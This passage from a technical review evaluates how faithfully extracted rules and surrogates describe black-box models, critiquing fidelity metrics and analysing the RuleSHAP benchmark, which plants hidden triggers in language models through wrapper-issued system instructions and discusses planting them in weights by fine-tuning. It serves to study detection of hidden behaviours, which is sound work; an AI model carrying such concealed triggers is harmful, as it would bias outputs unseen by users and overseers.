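*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) scores numerical surrogates by relative error instead. For each input, it divides the difference between the model's and the surrogate's outputs by the larger of their absolute values, then subtracts the average from 1. This can give a useless surrogate a high score. If half of the explanations have 900 characters and half have 1,100, a surrogate that always outputs 1,000 scores 0.90, though its $R^2$ is 0. Near zero, the measure penalizes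 small errors heavily. A surrogate that gives a sentiment of −0.01 where the model gives 0.01 scores −1 on that input, so the measure suits lengths better than sentiment.

### The trivial baseline in practice

Ramon and colleagues' results show how much a missing baseline can hide. They extracted at most 32 rules from logistic regression models trained on very large numbers of features, such as every word in a collection of posts. They set each model's cut-off so that it labels about as many inputs "yes" as the training data contain. The class shares therefore give approximate scores for two trivial surrogates, one that always gives the commoner label and one that always gives "yes":

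| Model's task | Agreement, commoner label | Agreement, rules | F1, always "yes" | F1, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a Flickr picture popular? | 63.1% | 63.2% | 53.9% | 0.8% |
| Is a news post about atheism? | 95.8% | 96.4% | 8.1% | 32.7% |
| Gender from 943 users' film viewing | 71.1% | 72.4% | 83.1% | 82.0% |

The Flickr rules agree with the model on nearly two thirds of pictures but find almost none of those it labels popular. The rules for news posts have the highest agreement of the three but still miss most of what the model does with its rare class. In the last row, "yes" is the more common label, and a surrogate with no rules would score slightly higher than the 82% F1 shown.

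A simple correction is the share of the baseline's errors that the rules remove, $(A-A_0)/(1-A_0)$, where $A$ is the rules' agreement and $A_0$ is the baseline's. The rule in the first example removes 60% of the errors. The news rules remove about 15%, the film rules 5%, and the Flickr rules less than 1%. When Ramon and colleagues replaced the individual Flickr features with 30 groups of related ones, agreement rose to 83.7%, and the rules removed 56% of the errors. The original Flickr rules therefore did poorly because of the features available to them, not because the model had no simple description.

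### Which inputs to score on

Rules can overfit even though the labels contain no mistakes, since they are the black-box model's actual outputs. In the extreme case, a list with a separate, very narrow rule for each of the 100 rejected applicants agrees perfectly with the model on the sample but may never apply to another applicant. CFIRE's smallest boxes have a milder form of this problem.

Ramon and colleagues measure their rules' fidelity on inputs that they didn't use to fit the model or the rules. In their tests, fidelity on those inputs usually rose with the number of feature groups up to a point and then fell, just as accuracy does when a model becomes too complex. Yuan and colleagues instead measure their rules' coverage on the same inputs used to build the rules and train the black-box model. That is reasonable for describing those inputs, but it probably overstates how well the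 rules would do on new ones.

The analyst must also choose between observed and synthetic inputs. Observed inputs show how well the rules describe the model in ordinary use, while synthetic inputs can test the rules in regions with few observed inputs. The choice changes how often the behaviour occurs, which alone can change every score. The next table shows this for the rule from the first example, with its error rates fixed so that it matches 90% of the inputs that show the behaviour and one in thirty of those that don't.

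| Share of inputs with the behaviour | Agreement if the rule never fires | Agreement | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

As the behaviour becomes more common, agreement falls slightly while the other scores rise steeply. A synthetic sample that contains a lot of the behaviour can therefore make a rule look precise even when most of its firings in ordinary use would be false alarms. At a frequency of 1%, the rule agrees with the model less often than a rule that never fires. Scores from the synthetic sample and from ordinary use measure different things, so it is best to report both, along with the behaviour's frequency in each sample.

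When a language model has been reduced to a table of ratings, RuleSHAP uses a nearest-neighbour lookup to fill in synthetic rows. Testing the rules on those rows would measure only their fidelity to the lookup, so the analyst needs new topics and new answers from the language model.

### Uncovered inputs and conflicting rules

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes two common ways to turn rules into a classifier. An unordered rule set gives "yes" if at least one rule fires and "no" otherwise. An ordered list gives the label of the first rule that fires, or a default label if none does. Both give every input exactly one label. CFIRE's rules, which name different classes, can leave an input with no label or with two, and measured fidelity then depends heavily on how such inputs are counted.

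Suppose that a list of this kind produces the following results on 1,000 inputs:

- On 700 inputs, every rule that fires names the same class, and this class is the model's in 670 cases.
- On 100 inputs, the rules conflict, and the most accurate rule gives the model's class in 60 cases.
- On 200 inputs, no rule fires, and the model's commonest class would be right in 120 cases.

| Method of counting | Agreement |
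|---|---|
| Leave out uncovered and conflicting inputs | 670/700 = 0.96 |
| Leave out uncovered inputs, let the most accurate rule decide conflicts | 730/800 = 0.91 |
| Also give uncovered inputs the commonest class | 850/1,000 = 0.85 |
| Count uncovered and conflicting inputs as errors | 670/1,000 = 0.67 |

All four figures describe the same rules. The third is the fairest measure of the rules as a working substitute for the model. The last better reflects what a reader can learn from the printed list, because a reader who finds no rule for an input, or two contradictory ones, doesn't know what the model will do. Reporting a score of 0.96 on covered inputs is fine if the coverage of 0.70 is reported with it.

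Some learners also count errors differently when selecting rules than when measuring final agreement. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that adds a penalty for every selected rule that wrongly fires on a "no" input. If three overlapping rules wrongly fire on the same input, that counts as three errors during selection but only one in the final agreement. The learner may therefore avoid overlapping rules even when the overlap doesn't lower agreement.

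### How many rules

Making a surrogate longer can usually increase its fidelity. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, treat this as a trade-off between fidelity, complexity and coverage. A surrogate that covers only part of the input space can be more faithful at the same size. An analyst can set any of the three as a requirement or include it as a penalty, depending on what the reader needs.

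Yuan and colleagues measured the trade-off on ten data sets. They fitted a random forest (a collection of decision trees grown on random samples of the data) to the black-box model's labels. They extracted rules from its branches, kept those that met a minimum precision and coverage, and selected as few as possible that together covered the data. Raising the minimum precision from 70% towards 90% produced longer rules that each covered fewer inputs. On two-class data sets, it also produced more rules. The rules' combined coverage dropped sharply on every data set as the minimum approached 90%, because too few rules were precise enough.

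Their selection also stops adding rules when the next one would cover less than 0.5% of the inputs. Like the pruning of CFIRE's lists, this can leave out the rule for a rare trigger while barely changing the scores. Omitting a rule that covers one input in 300 lowers coverage by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Ramon and colleagues limit each rule to five conditions by restricting tree depth. Fidelity generally rose with depth, but it hardly changed for the news posts and the smaller set of film viewers, so a much shorter list would have worked as well there. Even five conditions may be more than people use. When Yuan and colleagues watched seven data scientists and domain experts at a bank work with extracted rules, the participants almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time.

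It helps to report fidelity at several lengths, such as the first 1, 5, 10 and 30 rules, with the trivial baseline as the value for no rules. If RuleSHAP reaches an $R^2$ of 0.6 with 400 rules and 0.1 with the first ten, someone who reads only those ten has an explanation with a fidelity of 0.1. Each shorter list needs to be refitted, or at least scored separately, because the coefficients in the full list were fitted with all the rules present.

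### Agreement on a sample and proven equality

All the scores so far come from a finite sample, so a surrogate with a perfect score can still disagree with the model on other inputs. If a surrogate matches the model on all of $n$ randomly drawn inputs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of disagreement is about $3/n$. For 1,000 inputs this is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 disagreements in a million inputs. If a trigger occurs in one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of not containing it. The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

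Vidal and Ferry call surrogates of this kind *empirical* and contrast them with *faithful* surrogates, which provably give the same output as the model everywhere in a chosen domain:

$$g(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal X$$

Such proofs are possible for some models. Vidal and Schiffer's "born-again trees" method (2020) turns a collection of decision trees into a single tree that makes identical predictions. The thresholds in the original trees divide the input space into boxes, and the collection's output is constant in each box. The algorithm searches over these boxes for the smallest tree that reproduces all the outputs.

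The difficulty of proving equality depends on the two models. For two decision trees, a program can compare the leaves in reasonable time. Deciding whether a single tree equals a collection of trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Modern solvers handle many useful cases, but a single tree may have to be very large to behave identically to the collection, and then the proof doesn't help a human reader.

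One compromise is to require the rules to match the model only on plausible inputs. A lender doesn't need a rule list to match its model for a 19-year-old with 40 years of employment. Vidal and Ferry report work on pruning tree collections that achieves smaller models by guaranteeing equality only in regions typical of the data, or only where the original model is confident. For rule extraction, restricting the guarantee to confident regions could be a mistake, because an unusual trigger may well lie where the model is unsure.

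They also describe a way to remove trees from a collection without changing its predictions. A solver searches for an input on which the pruned and original collections disagree. The program then requires them to agree on that input, refits the weights and repeats the search until the solver proves that no such input exists. An analyst can apply the same loop to extracted rules by searching for inputs on which the rules and the model disagree and adding them to the data. Even if the search has to stop before reaching a proof, a rule list for which it finds no further disagreements has passed a harder test than random sampling.

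There is no prospect of such a proof for language models, because their inputs are all possible texts. A program could check whether a RuleSHAP list matches the nearest-neighbour lookup on each of the almost 49 million combinations of topic ratings, but a complete match would prove only that the list is equivalent to the lookup, not to the language model.

### Comparing the features as well as the outputs

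Two models can give the same outputs on a sample for different reasons, so some researchers also compare explanations of the two models. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between outputs external fidelity and agreement between decision processes internal fidelity. It describes internal fidelity as notably hard to assess, and the usual substitute is to compare the two models' rankings of feature importance. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a version of this comparison that computes SHAP values for both models at the same inputs and averages the overlap between their top $k$ features.

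The name "internal fidelity" is too strong, because SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs. Two models with the same output for every possible input have the same SHAP values, even if they work differently inside. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an open language model can explain a closed one, separates three levels more clearly: similar predictions, similar attributions and similar internal mechanisms. The first two can be measured from the models' output probabilities alone, but comparing mechanisms requires access to the models' internals.

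Comparing SHAP values can still reveal differences that comparing predictions on a sample misses, because SHAP runs both models on combinations of features that the sample may lack. It could expose a surrogate that relies on a feature correlated with the one the model uses. In practice, models with similar predictions often have similar SHAP values. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), which replaces slow simulators with faster models, found a correlation of about 0.85 between the two kinds of similarity. It treats such consistency as a sign that a surrogate's internal causal mapping is robust. A simpler explanation is that similar functions have similar SHAP values.

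Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu (2026), in *CyTReX*, turn the comparison into a single score. CyTReX helps security analysts investigate suspicious network traffic in power systems with many small sources, such as solar panels and batteries. It explains an attack classifier with both SHAP values and surrogate rules, then checks whether they agree. If the rules use the set of features $F_r$, the program takes the same number of top SHAP features, $k=\max(1,|F_r|)$, and computes

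$$S_{rs}=0.45\,O+0.10\,D+0.45\,C$$

$O$ is the overlap between the two sets of features, $D$ is the agreement on the direction of their effects, and $C$ measures how many of the rules' features are among the top $k$ SHAP features. $D$ has a low weight because a SHAP value and a tree branch can point in different directions even when both identify a relevant feature.

$O$ and $C$ measure nearly the same thing. The two sets have equal size, so for a given $k$ both numbers depend only on how many features the sets share, and that one count determines 90% of the score. If the rules use all the features of an eleven-feature model, the top eleven SHAP features are the same eleven, and the score is at least 0.9 regardless of the model. With eight of eleven features, two sets chosen at random would share 73% of their members on average, so the score needs a baseline, as label agreement does.

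It also leaves out most of what a rule contains. The rules "reject if income is at most 30" and "reject if income is above 30" use the same feature, so reversing every rule in a list lowers the score by at most 0.1. Thresholds don't affect the score, and neither does the difference between "and" and "or". *Unifying VXAI* describes another method, comparing counterfactuals (the changed inputs that would alter each model's output), which would catch some of these errors. If the model's income threshold is 30 and the surrogate's is 45, an applicant with an income of 25 needs an increase of more than 5 to be accepted by the model and more than 20 to be accepted by the surrogate.

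CyTReX uses the consistency score to adjust the classifier's confidence:

$$\text{Conf}_v=\text{Conf}_m\,(0.5+0.5\,V),\qquad V=\max(S_{rs},\,0.5\,Q_r)$$

$Q_r$ combines the surrogate's fidelity, weighted at 0.65, with a measure of the number of rules. A classifier confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.94 when $V$ is 0.9 and 0.50 when $V$ is 0. But two explanations can agree perfectly about why a classifier made a wrong decision. When Popoola and colleagues tested two kinds of reconnaissance that the classifier had never seen, the full system ranked a replay attack first for both. They call the weights design parameters. They give no values of $S_{rs}$ for their test cases, so its usefulness as a warning is unknown.

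The overlap in CyTReX at least compares two separate explanations, since Popoola and colleagues don't describe using SHAP values to build their rules. SHAP-based extraction doesn't produce rules that are separate from the SHAP values. If a method allows only the top $k$ SHAP features into the rules, every feature in the rules is necessarily a top SHAP feature. RuleSHAP's weights have a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose two of eleven features have SHAP weights of 0.25 each and the other nine share the rest equally. In a tree with five levels, each of the two has a 76% chance of being drawn at least once, against 25% for each of the others. Each of the two would therefore appear in about three times as many trees as each of the others, even if the outputs were random noise.

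A control run can measure this effect. The analyst keeps the SHAP weights, shuffles the model's outputs among the inputs, extracts the same number of rules again and calculates the overlap. Only overlap beyond that level is evidence about the model. A low overlap in the real run is more informative, because it means the rules left out features that the method favoured. A near-duplicate may have replaced such a feature, or the feature may act through a combination that the trees never tried. Its SHAP weight may also have been too high, in which case omitting it is correct.

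## Testing the method on triggers that are known

A shuffled control can show that a rule list contains more than chance, but not that its rules are the right ones. For most models, nobody has a correct list to compare with. If age and years of employment rise together in a sample, a rule about either may match a lender's decisions equally well, so fidelity on that sample can't show which feature the model uses. To address this, researchers plant a trigger themselves and check whether the method finds it.

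### The RuleSHAP benchmark

Sovrano planted triggers in five language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama-3.1. Newer models have since replaced all five. The topics and their eleven ratings are those described earlier.

The planting happens outside the model. A Python program, the wrapper, receives a topic and looks up its ratings. If they meet a condition, the wrapper sends the model a system instruction, which is text that comes before the user's request and shapes the reply. There are three instruction templates, in increasing order of complexity:

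| Template | Condition on the ratings | Instruction | Outputs it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | commonality at most 4 | one short sentence (otherwise at least three long paragraphs) | length, information overload, oversimplification |
| Conjunctive | commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3 | several paragraphs | the same three |
| | positivity at least 4 | sceptical, subjective language | subjectivity, framing |
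| Non-convex | both conjunctive-template conditions | as above | the same five |
| | interdisciplinarity 1, 3 or 5 | convoluted language | readability |

This gives 3, 5 and 6 trigger-output pairs, or 14 per model and 70 in total. The last template is called non-convex because its condition has gaps at 2 and 4. No single threshold rule can express that condition, so a rule list needs a separate rule for each of the three ratings.

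The grades overlap more than their names suggest. Two of the five pairs in the conjunctive template depend only on positivity, and five of the six pairs in the non-convex template come from the conjunctive template.

Sovrano counts a trigger as found only if the extracted list contains a rule with the same features and thresholds. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If the right rule for trigger $b$ is at position $r_b$ in the list, then

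$$\text{MRR@}k=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\frac{\mathbf 1[r_b\le k]}{r_b}$$

where $B$ is the set of triggers and $k$ is how far down the list the search goes. Suppose the right rules for four triggers are first, second, fifth and missing. MRR@1 is 1/4, or 0.25. MRR@3 adds half a point for the second trigger and is 1.5/4, or 0.375. MRR@10 also adds a fifth of a point for the third trigger, for a total of 0.425. At $k=1$ the score is simply the share of triggers whose rule comes first.

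### What the methods recovered

In the June 2026 version of Sovrano's paper, exact recovery at rank 1 averages 0.571 for RuleSHAP, 0.314 for RuleFit and 0 for decision trees. Because every model has 14 pairs, these averages convert into counts, which are easier to compare:

| Method | Single-feature (of 15) | Conjunctive (of 25) | Non-convex (of 30) | All (of 70) | Average rules per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
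| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 951 |
| RuleFit | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 1,771 |
| RuleFit with XGBoost | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 2,732 |
| RuleSHAP, SHAP weights only in the LASSO | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1,864 |
| RuleSHAP, SHAP weights only in the trees | 10 | 13 | 10 | 33 | 2,076 |
| RuleSHAP | 10 | 18 | 12 | 40 | 1,551 |

RuleSHAP's shares for the three templates are 0.67, 0.72 and 0.40, and RuleFit's are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.27. The difference is largest on the conjunctive template, where SHAP should help most.

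The decision trees scored zero, but they may still predict the model's outputs well. A large tree's rules are its full paths from root to leaf, and a path with five or ten conditions can't exactly match a trigger with one or two.

RuleSHAP's score also changes little further down the list. The right rule comes first for 40 of the 70 pairs. The published scores imply that it comes second or third for about ten more and between fourth and tenth for a few. For roughly 18 pairs, the right rule is not among the first ten.

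RuleSHAP put the right rule first for 11 of 14 pairs on GPT-4o but only 5 of 14 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In an error analysis, Sovrano found that many of the wrong rules for GPT-3.5 Turbo were close to the trigger but had incorrect conditions, and suggests that this happened because the model's collection of topics was smaller. The number of topics can't fully explain the differences between models, though, because the smaller Llama-3.1 had the largest collection and RuleSHAP recovered only 7 of its 14 pairs.

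Another difference is between outputs that software measures, such as length, and those that a language model rates. Sovrano gives separate results without the ratings:

| Outputs | RuleSHAP | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|
| Length, subjectivity, readability | 20 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Model's ratings of overload, oversimplification, framing | 20 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Eleven of RuleSHAP's 18 extra recoveries are on the rated outputs, which Sovrano regards as supplementary. On the measured outputs alone, RuleSHAP leads 0.67 to 0.43. The two methods tie on GPT-4o mini, with three out of six each.

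A condition with gaps is hard to express, but that doesn't fully explain the low score on the non-convex template, because only 5 of the 30 pairs have such a condition. The other 25 have the same triggers as in the conjunctive template, where RuleSHAP recovered 18. Here it recovered at most 12 of them, even if it failed on every pair with gaps. Adding the instruction to write convoluted prose therefore made the other triggers harder to find. The instructions probably interfere with one another, since convoluted prose is often longer and more overloading, whatever the topic's commonality. This matters because real models are likely to have many overlapping habits rather than one trigger at a time.

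### Finding the trigger and predicting the behaviour

RuleSHAP and RuleFit differ clearly in exact recovery but barely in fidelity. The median MCC (the agreement score from the previous section) of the top-ranked rule is 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit.

For example, suppose that the 25 combinations of the two ratings are equally common. The trigger "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3" applies to six of them.

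| Top-ranked rule | Combinations where it fires | MCC with the trigger | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| commonality ≤ 2 and positivity ≥ 3 | 6 | 1.00 | yes |
| commonality ≤ 2 and positivity ≥ 2 | 8 | 0.82 | no |
| commonality ≤ 2 and positivity ≥ 4 | 4 | 0.78 | no |
| commonality ≤ 3 and positivity ≥ 3 | 9 | 0.75 | no |
| commonality ≤ 2 | 10 | 0.69 | no |
| positivity ≥ 3 | 15 | 0.46 | no |

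A rule with one threshold a single step off has an MCC of about 0.8. A rule that leaves out a whole condition can score only a little lower, as the rule with commonality alone does at 0.69. A high MCC therefore doesn't mean that the rule includes all the right features. Exact recovery is too strict, because it gives a rule with a threshold one step off the same score as a rule about an irrelevant feature.

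Which score matters depends on the purpose. Either method's top rule could be used to predict roughly which explanations will be long, but finding the line of code behind the behaviour requires the actual condition, which RuleSHAP found nearly twice as often. A benchmark would be more useful if it also counted rules with the right features but slightly wrong thresholds. These are much easier to correct than rules with the wrong features, because one can test a few topics on each side of the threshold.

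The two published results are also hard to reconcile if read in the simplest way. A rule with exactly the trigger's conditions fires on exactly the trigger's topics, so its MCC with the trigger is 1. If 40 of RuleSHAP's 70 top-ranked rules matched their triggers exactly, the median MCC over the 70 pairs would be 1, not 0.76. The reported figure may instead be a median of averages, the matching may accept rules that fire on somewhat different topics, or the MCC may compare the rule with something other than the trigger. Anyone reusing these figures should check the released code to see which explanation is right. Until then, the near-tie is weaker evidence than the difference in exact recovery.

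### Where the gain comes from

In Sovrano's ablations, which switch off one part of the method at a time, most of the gain comes from the SHAP weights in the trees. Using SHAP weights only in the trees raises recovery from 13 pairs to 33, while using them only in the LASSO leaves it at 13. Using them in both raises recovery to 40, and all seven additional pairs belong to the two more complex templates. The larger effect of the tree weights is consistent with how the method works, because the LASSO can only choose among rules that the trees have produced. The LASSO weights also shorten the list of rules, by about a quarter when the trees are weighted and about a third when they aren't.

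The comparison of 13 with 33 probably overstates the benefit of the SHAP weights. Sovrano describes RuleFit with XGBoost as equivalent to RuleSHAP with all feature weights set to 1. By that description, its trees still test one feature per level, drawn at random from the eleven, which may be why it does worse than ordinary RuleFit, which recovers 22. Part of the improvement from the SHAP weights would then only make up for the random draw. A fairer control would let XGBoost choose among all the features at every split and keep the rest of the pipeline the same.

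RuleSHAP can work even when SHAP doesn't rank the right feature first. Sovrano also scored SHAP alone on how highly it ranked the triggers' features. For the single-feature trigger, which used commonality, the scores correspond to first place on the two GPT-4o models, second on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fourth on the larger Llama model and seventh on the smaller one. RuleSHAP still put the right rule first for two of the three outputs on each Llama model. This gives some support for using SHAP to screen features rather than as a final measure of their importance.

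A study of a different task suggests that SHAP rankings may not help everywhere. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined attackers who copy a classifier by changing a few features of known inputs, collecting the classifier's answers and training a surrogate on them. They compared changing the features that SHAP ranked highest with changing the same number of random features. Across 30 combinations of data set and model type, using the SHAP ranking instead of random features changed the surrogate's agreement with the classifier by an average of −0.16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35.

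The average combines large gains and large losses. On the mushroom data, the SHAP ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points for a decision tree classifier and lowered it by 11.2 for a logistic regression. The ranking helped in 19 of the 30 combinations, but the losses were larger than the gains. Magara and colleagues found no general rule to predict which classifiers would benefit.

This doesn't contradict the ablations. The attacker can make up to 1,000 queries on most of the data sets, so random choices soon reach every feature. In RuleSHAP, a wrong draw uses up one of only five levels in a tree, so choosing at random does much more harm. The outcomes also differ, since the attack is judged by agreement with the classifier and RuleSHAP by exact recovery of a condition. RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit in fidelity is also close to zero. Together, the results suggest that SHAP can help a surrogate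 find the right condition without making it match the model more closely.

### How sparse the lists are

RuleSHAP returned between 943 rules (for GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 2,316 rules (for GPT-4o) in total over the 14 pairs, or about 67 to 165 per pair. This is very sparse by LASSO standards, given the thousands of candidates that the trees supply, but it is still a lot to read. At 20 seconds a rule, reading 165 rules takes 55 minutes, and the answer for most outputs is a single rule.

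Some of the other rules may be correct, because the models have tendencies of their own, such as writing more about technical topics, that the wrapper doesn't remove. The benchmark can't distinguish rules that describe these tendencies from noise, because exact recovery counts only the trigger's rule. Sovrano says that MRR may underestimate faithfulness but never overestimates it. That is true for finding the trigger but not for the list as a whole, because a list with the right rule first and 99 spurious ones after it gets a perfect score.

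Someone using RuleSHAP on an unfamiliar model doesn't know which rule is the trigger, or whether there is one, so they need to know how often a top-ranked rule is false. Running the method without a planted trigger, or with shuffled outputs, would give an estimate. It would be useful to find that the top rule's coefficient is far larger in runs with a trigger than in runs without one.

### What planting through a wrapper can test

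The wrapper sends each instruction under an exactly known condition, based on the same ratings that the extractor later receives. This makes the test easier, in at least two ways, than searching for a real behaviour.

Every trigger is a condition on features in the table, but real behaviour could depend on something outside the eleven ratings, such as a company's name in the topic. RuleSHAP couldn't express that condition. If topics with the name were also common and positive, it might return a strong rule about commonality and positivity instead. To test for this, an experimenter could plant a trigger on the name and leave the name out of the table. RuleSHAP should then return no strong rule, or at least a warning that the rules fit poorly.

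The ratings also contain no error relative to the trigger, because the wrapper treats a topic that the model rates 2 for commonality as a 2. A language model's real behaviour would depend on its internal representation of the topic, which may not match the rating it gives when asked. Suppose a behaviour applies to 20% of topics, and the ratings put 10% of the topics with the behaviour and 10% of those without it on the wrong side of the condition. In 100 topics, the correct rule would fire on 18 of the 20 that show the behaviour and on 8 of the 80 that don't. Its MCC would be only 0.73, and a different rule could score higher by chance.

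The wrapper does not guarantee that the model follows the instruction. On the smaller Llama-3.1, interdisciplinarity barely predicted readability, although the wrapper sent the instruction about convoluted prose. Either the model mostly ignored the instruction or the instruction's effect was hard to measure. A method that does not find this trigger may be describing the model's behavior correctly, but the benchmark still counts a miss. Comparing outputs on the same topics with and without the instruction would show which explanation is right.

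When models did comply, the effects could be very large, and so much easier to find than a subtle bias would be. In Sovrano's examples for the single-feature template, the explanation of "Age and Gender Parity Measures" is one 26-word sentence, while the explanation of "Air Pollution" has three paragraphs and more than 300 words.

The triggers aren't rare either. If all ratings are equally common, each condition in the table applies to between 24% and 80% of topics. So the benchmark hardly tests Sovrano's decision to leave coverage out of the ranking, or how often the LASSO drops the rule for a rare trigger.

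Most importantly, the condition is in the Python program. The language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same with and without the trigger. RuleSHAP explains the program and the model as one system, so recovering the condition shows that it can find a pattern in that system's inputs and outputs, but not whether it could find a trigger that training had put into the weights. The test is still relevant to companies that build products on someone else's model, because hidden system instructions are a realistic source of bias in those products.

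Planting a trigger in the weights by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) would be closer to the harder case, but it would make the true trigger less certain. A model trained to write long explanations of uncommon, positive topics might learn a somewhat different condition that fits the training examples just as well. A rule that didn't match the intended trigger could then still correctly describe what the model learned.

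### How strong the comparison is

Sovrano compares RuleSHAP with RuleFit using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences between two methods by size and checks whether one method has most of the large ones. The reported p-value is 0.0008, but the paper doesn't state what the pairs are. They can't be the five models. If RuleSHAP wins on all five, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is

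$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^5=0.031$$

The test must therefore use the individual trigger-output pairs, of which there are 70.

The 70 pairs are far from independent experiments. All 14 pairs on a model share its topics and ratings. The three outputs for one length instruction measure closely related things, and the non-convex template repeats five pairs from the conjunctive one. The benchmark has only four different conditions, so the 70 pairs come from at most 20 combinations of condition and model.

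Using the models as units is safer. RuleSHAP recovered more pairs than RuleFit on all five models: 5 against 4, 9 against 5, 11 against 7, 7 against 3 and 8 against 3. That gives a one-sided p-value of 0.031, or 0.063 two-sided. This is much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.0008, and it covers only these four conditions.

The choice of SHAP summary also gives RuleSHAP an advantage, because Sovrano chose the mean plus the standard deviation based on its results on the same benchmark used to test the whole method. The effect may be small, since there were only three summaries to choose from. Choosing the summary on some triggers and testing the method on others would remove the doubt.

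### A planted effect in sales forecasts

Planting also works for numerical data, where it can test the SHAP values without any rules. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, explained a forecasting system that combines many models. They trained a surrogate with LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, to imitate the system's forecasts of daily sales in 70 departments of Walmart stores. They then added an artificial price feature with a known effect, retrained the surrogate and computed SHAP values for the price. The correlation between these values and the known effect was 0.961.

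The result is encouraging for the attribution step, but it is weaker evidence about extraction. Correlation ignores scale, so SHAP values half as large as the true effect would still have a correlation of 1 with it. Zhao and Ma note that the two scales differ in their plot. They also retrained the LightGBM surrogate but don't describe retraining the forecasting system. The test therefore seems to show that SHAP can recover an effect LightGBM has learned, but not that LightGBM would learn such an effect from the forecasting system.

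Zhao and Ma also warn that their test mainly covers the effect of a single feature and may not carry over to interactions. Such a price effect is comparable to Sovrano's single-feature trigger, but it gives no reason to expect success with "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3", where the effect of one feature depends on the other.

### Planting a trigger in one's own data

An analyst can use the same approach before trusting an extraction from a new model. RuleSHAP works from a table of recorded outputs, so planting a trigger requires no new queries. For instance, the analyst can pick a condition, add 300 characters to the recorded length of every topic that meets it, then recalculate the SHAP values and rerun the rest of the extraction.

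Repeating the test with different conditions, smaller effects and lower coverage gives a detection limit. Suppose RuleSHAP ranks the planted rule in its top ten in 90% of tests when the rule adds 300 characters to 10% of topics, but in only 20% of tests when it covers 2% of topics. Finding no suspicious rule is then fairly good evidence against a trigger with that effect on 10% of topics, but almost no evidence against one that covers 2%. The limit applies only to triggers whose conditions use features in the table, and the method could still miss a trigger that also changes how the model rates its topics.

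## Testing whether the rules are stable

An analyst who hasn't planted a trigger can still repeat the extraction with something changed and check whether the same rules appear. Rules taken from trees often change. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) cites Breiman's observation that randomly removing just 2–3% of the training data can produce quite a different tree.

Several parts of an extraction can be changed, ideally one at a time:

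| What to change | Likely reason if the rules change |
|---|---|
| Random seed of the SHAP explainer | It averages over too few feature orders |
| Random seed of the tree learner | There are too few trees, or near-identical rules compete |
| Sample of inputs | Some rules fit accidents of the sample |
| Background | The rules depend on what SHAP compares the inputs with |
| Feature encoding | The same information is divided among different columns |
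| Attribution method | The methods disagree about which features matter |
| Black-box model, replaced by an equally accurate one | The two models may behave differently |

Replacing the model differs from the other tests because two equally accurate models can behave differently, so two different lists of rules may both be right. When the model stays the same, so does its behaviour, and a different list means that one of the lists is wrong or incomplete, or that the same behaviour has more than one description.

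### Measuring the overlap between two lists

Bénard and colleagues measure stability with the Dice-Sorensen index, which is the number of shared rules divided by the average length of the two lists:

$$S=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have no rule in common. Suppose two runs on a lender's model give these conditions for rejection, with income and debt in thousands:

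| First run | Second run |
|---|---|
| debt > 25 | debt > 25 |
| age ≤ 24.5 and income ≤ 30 | age ≤ 24.5 and income ≤ 30 |
| income ≤ 18.2 | income ≤ 18.4 |
| years employed ≤ 1 | rents home |

The lists share two rules, so the index is $2\times2/(4+4)=0.5$. The Jaccard index, another common measure, divides the number of shared rules by the number of distinct rules across both lists, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the index.

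The two income rules count as different even if no applicant earns between 18,200 and 18,400. Trees usually cut halfway between two observations, and Bénard and colleagues show that if the features are continuous, trees grown on two independent samples have zero probability of cutting at exactly the same value, so without rounding the overlap would be 0 however similar the rules were. Rounding the income thresholds to the nearest thousand makes both 18,000 and raises the index to 0.75.

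Rounding can also separate thresholds that are close together, since 18.4 becomes 18 and 18.6 becomes 19. SIRUS, the rule learner that Bénard and colleagues designed for stability, avoids this by letting its trees cut a numeric feature only at its deciles, the nine values that divide the sample into ten equal parts. This makes rare conditions hard to describe, because a rule with a single threshold must cover at least about 10% of the inputs. If a model treats the lowest 2% of incomes differently, SIRUS can't isolate them by income alone.

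For RuleSHAP, the topic ratings already provide a grid, because five possible values leave only four useful places to cut. A program that compares thresholds as printed could still treat equivalent rules as different. One of Sovrano's rules requires negativity above 0.89, which selects the same topics as "above 0.9" because no rating lies between 0.8 and 1.

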